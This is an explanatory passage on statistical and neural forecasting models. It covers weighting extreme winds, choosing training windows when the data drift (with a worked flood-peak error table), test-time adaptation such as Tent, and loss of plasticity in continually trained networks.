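In linear models, improving forecasts of strong winds made forecasts of ordinary winds worse. The best neural networks improved on strong winds without getting significantly worse on ordinary ones. This makes sense because a model too simple to fit both must fit one less well, and the weights determine which. The best weights differed between models, so they have to be tuned for each one. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) found the same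 trade-off and proposed reducing it by either training on a mixture of the ordinary and weighted scores or blending the forecasts of two models, each trained on one of the scores.

In the Dutch study, one in a hundred training measurements, or about 235, was above 15.4 metres a second. Extra weight cannot help with an event that has no such examples in the data.

### How much of the past to keep

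If the process is changing, old data can be misleading. Modellers usually retrain the model periodically, for example every year, either on all the data so far or on a sliding window of the most recent years. A longer window reduces the effect of chance, but more of its data come from conditions that no longer hold.

Suppose the town's average yearly flood peak is rising by $d=0.5$ mm a year, and individual peaks vary around it with a standard deviation of $\sigma=10$ mm. To estimate next year's average, the modeller takes the mean of the last $n$ peaks. The middle of that window is $(n+1)/2$ years before next year, so the estimate is too low by $d(n+1)/2$. The expected squared error is

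$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{d^2(n+1)^2}{4}$$

| Years in the window | Squared error from chance | Squared error from drift | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 2.3 | 4.7 mm |
| 9 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 mm |
| 20 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 5.7 mm |
| 40 | 2.5 | 105.1 | 10.4 mm |

The best window is nine years, and using all 40 would more than double the typical error. Without drift, 40 years would be best, with an error of 1.6 mm. The best length is roughly $(2\sigma^2/d^2)^{1/3}$, so if the drift were eight times as fast, the window should be about a quarter as long. Nobody knows the drift rate $d$, and it is hard to estimate from 40 noisy values.

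Short windows are especially bad for extremes. Even if the river were not changing, a nine-year record would have only a 9% chance of containing a 100-year flood, compared with 33% for a 40-year record. A modeller could keep the large floods from the older data and drop only the ordinary days, but this assumes that the river still responds to large storms as it used to, and paving may have changed that. Gradually reducing the weight of older data, or training on all the data and then fine-tuning on recent years, is a compromise between keeping the old data and dropping it.

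A sudden change causes a different problem. Three years after the hillside is paved, two-thirds of the data in a nine-year window still come from before the paving. Drift alarms can show a modeller when to shorten the window, but the new model then has very little data to train on. EDF's demand model adapted to the 2020 lockdown despite this shortage because fine-tuning had to change only a few of its weights.

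### Adapting without waiting for outcomes

Retraining requires measured outcomes. Test-time adaptation changes a network while it is in use, often from the new inputs alone. A well-known example is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021 for image classifiers. It updates the network's normalisation layers to suit each batch of new images, and adjusts a few weights to reduce the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

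$$-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

which is low when the network is confident. On photographs damaged by blur, noise or simulated fog, this substantially reduced the number of errors, although the network received no correct answers.

But a network can also become confident by giving the same answer to every image. In 2023, Press, Schneider and colleagues tested adaptation methods on long streams of photographs in which the type of damage kept changing. All but one of the existing methods eventually did worse than a network that had not adapted. Resetting the network to its original weights at regular intervals worked as well as the existing methods or better.

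Adapting a model from inputs alone suits a change such as a new camera, where pictures look different but mean the same thing. It cannot correct a flood model after a hillside is paved, because paving changes the runoff but not the weather inputs.

### Loss of plasticity

A network that keeps learning for a long time may become worse at learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Its accuracy on new photographs of the current pair fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. This loss of ability to learn new tasks is different from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old ones.

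In the affected networks, many units had stopped responding to any input, the weights had grown large and the remaining units had become less varied. The researchers largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of the least useful units to new random weights. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, also from 2024, Lyle and colleagues found several independent causes, so fixing one was not always enough. Combining layer normalisation with a penalty on large weights worked well in their tests.

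A river model updated once a year would go through far fewer than 2,000 changes, so the loss may be small. Retraining from new random weights avoids the loss and is practical for river models. Ryd and Nearing's network took 30 hours to train on 6,375 basins with one graphics processor.
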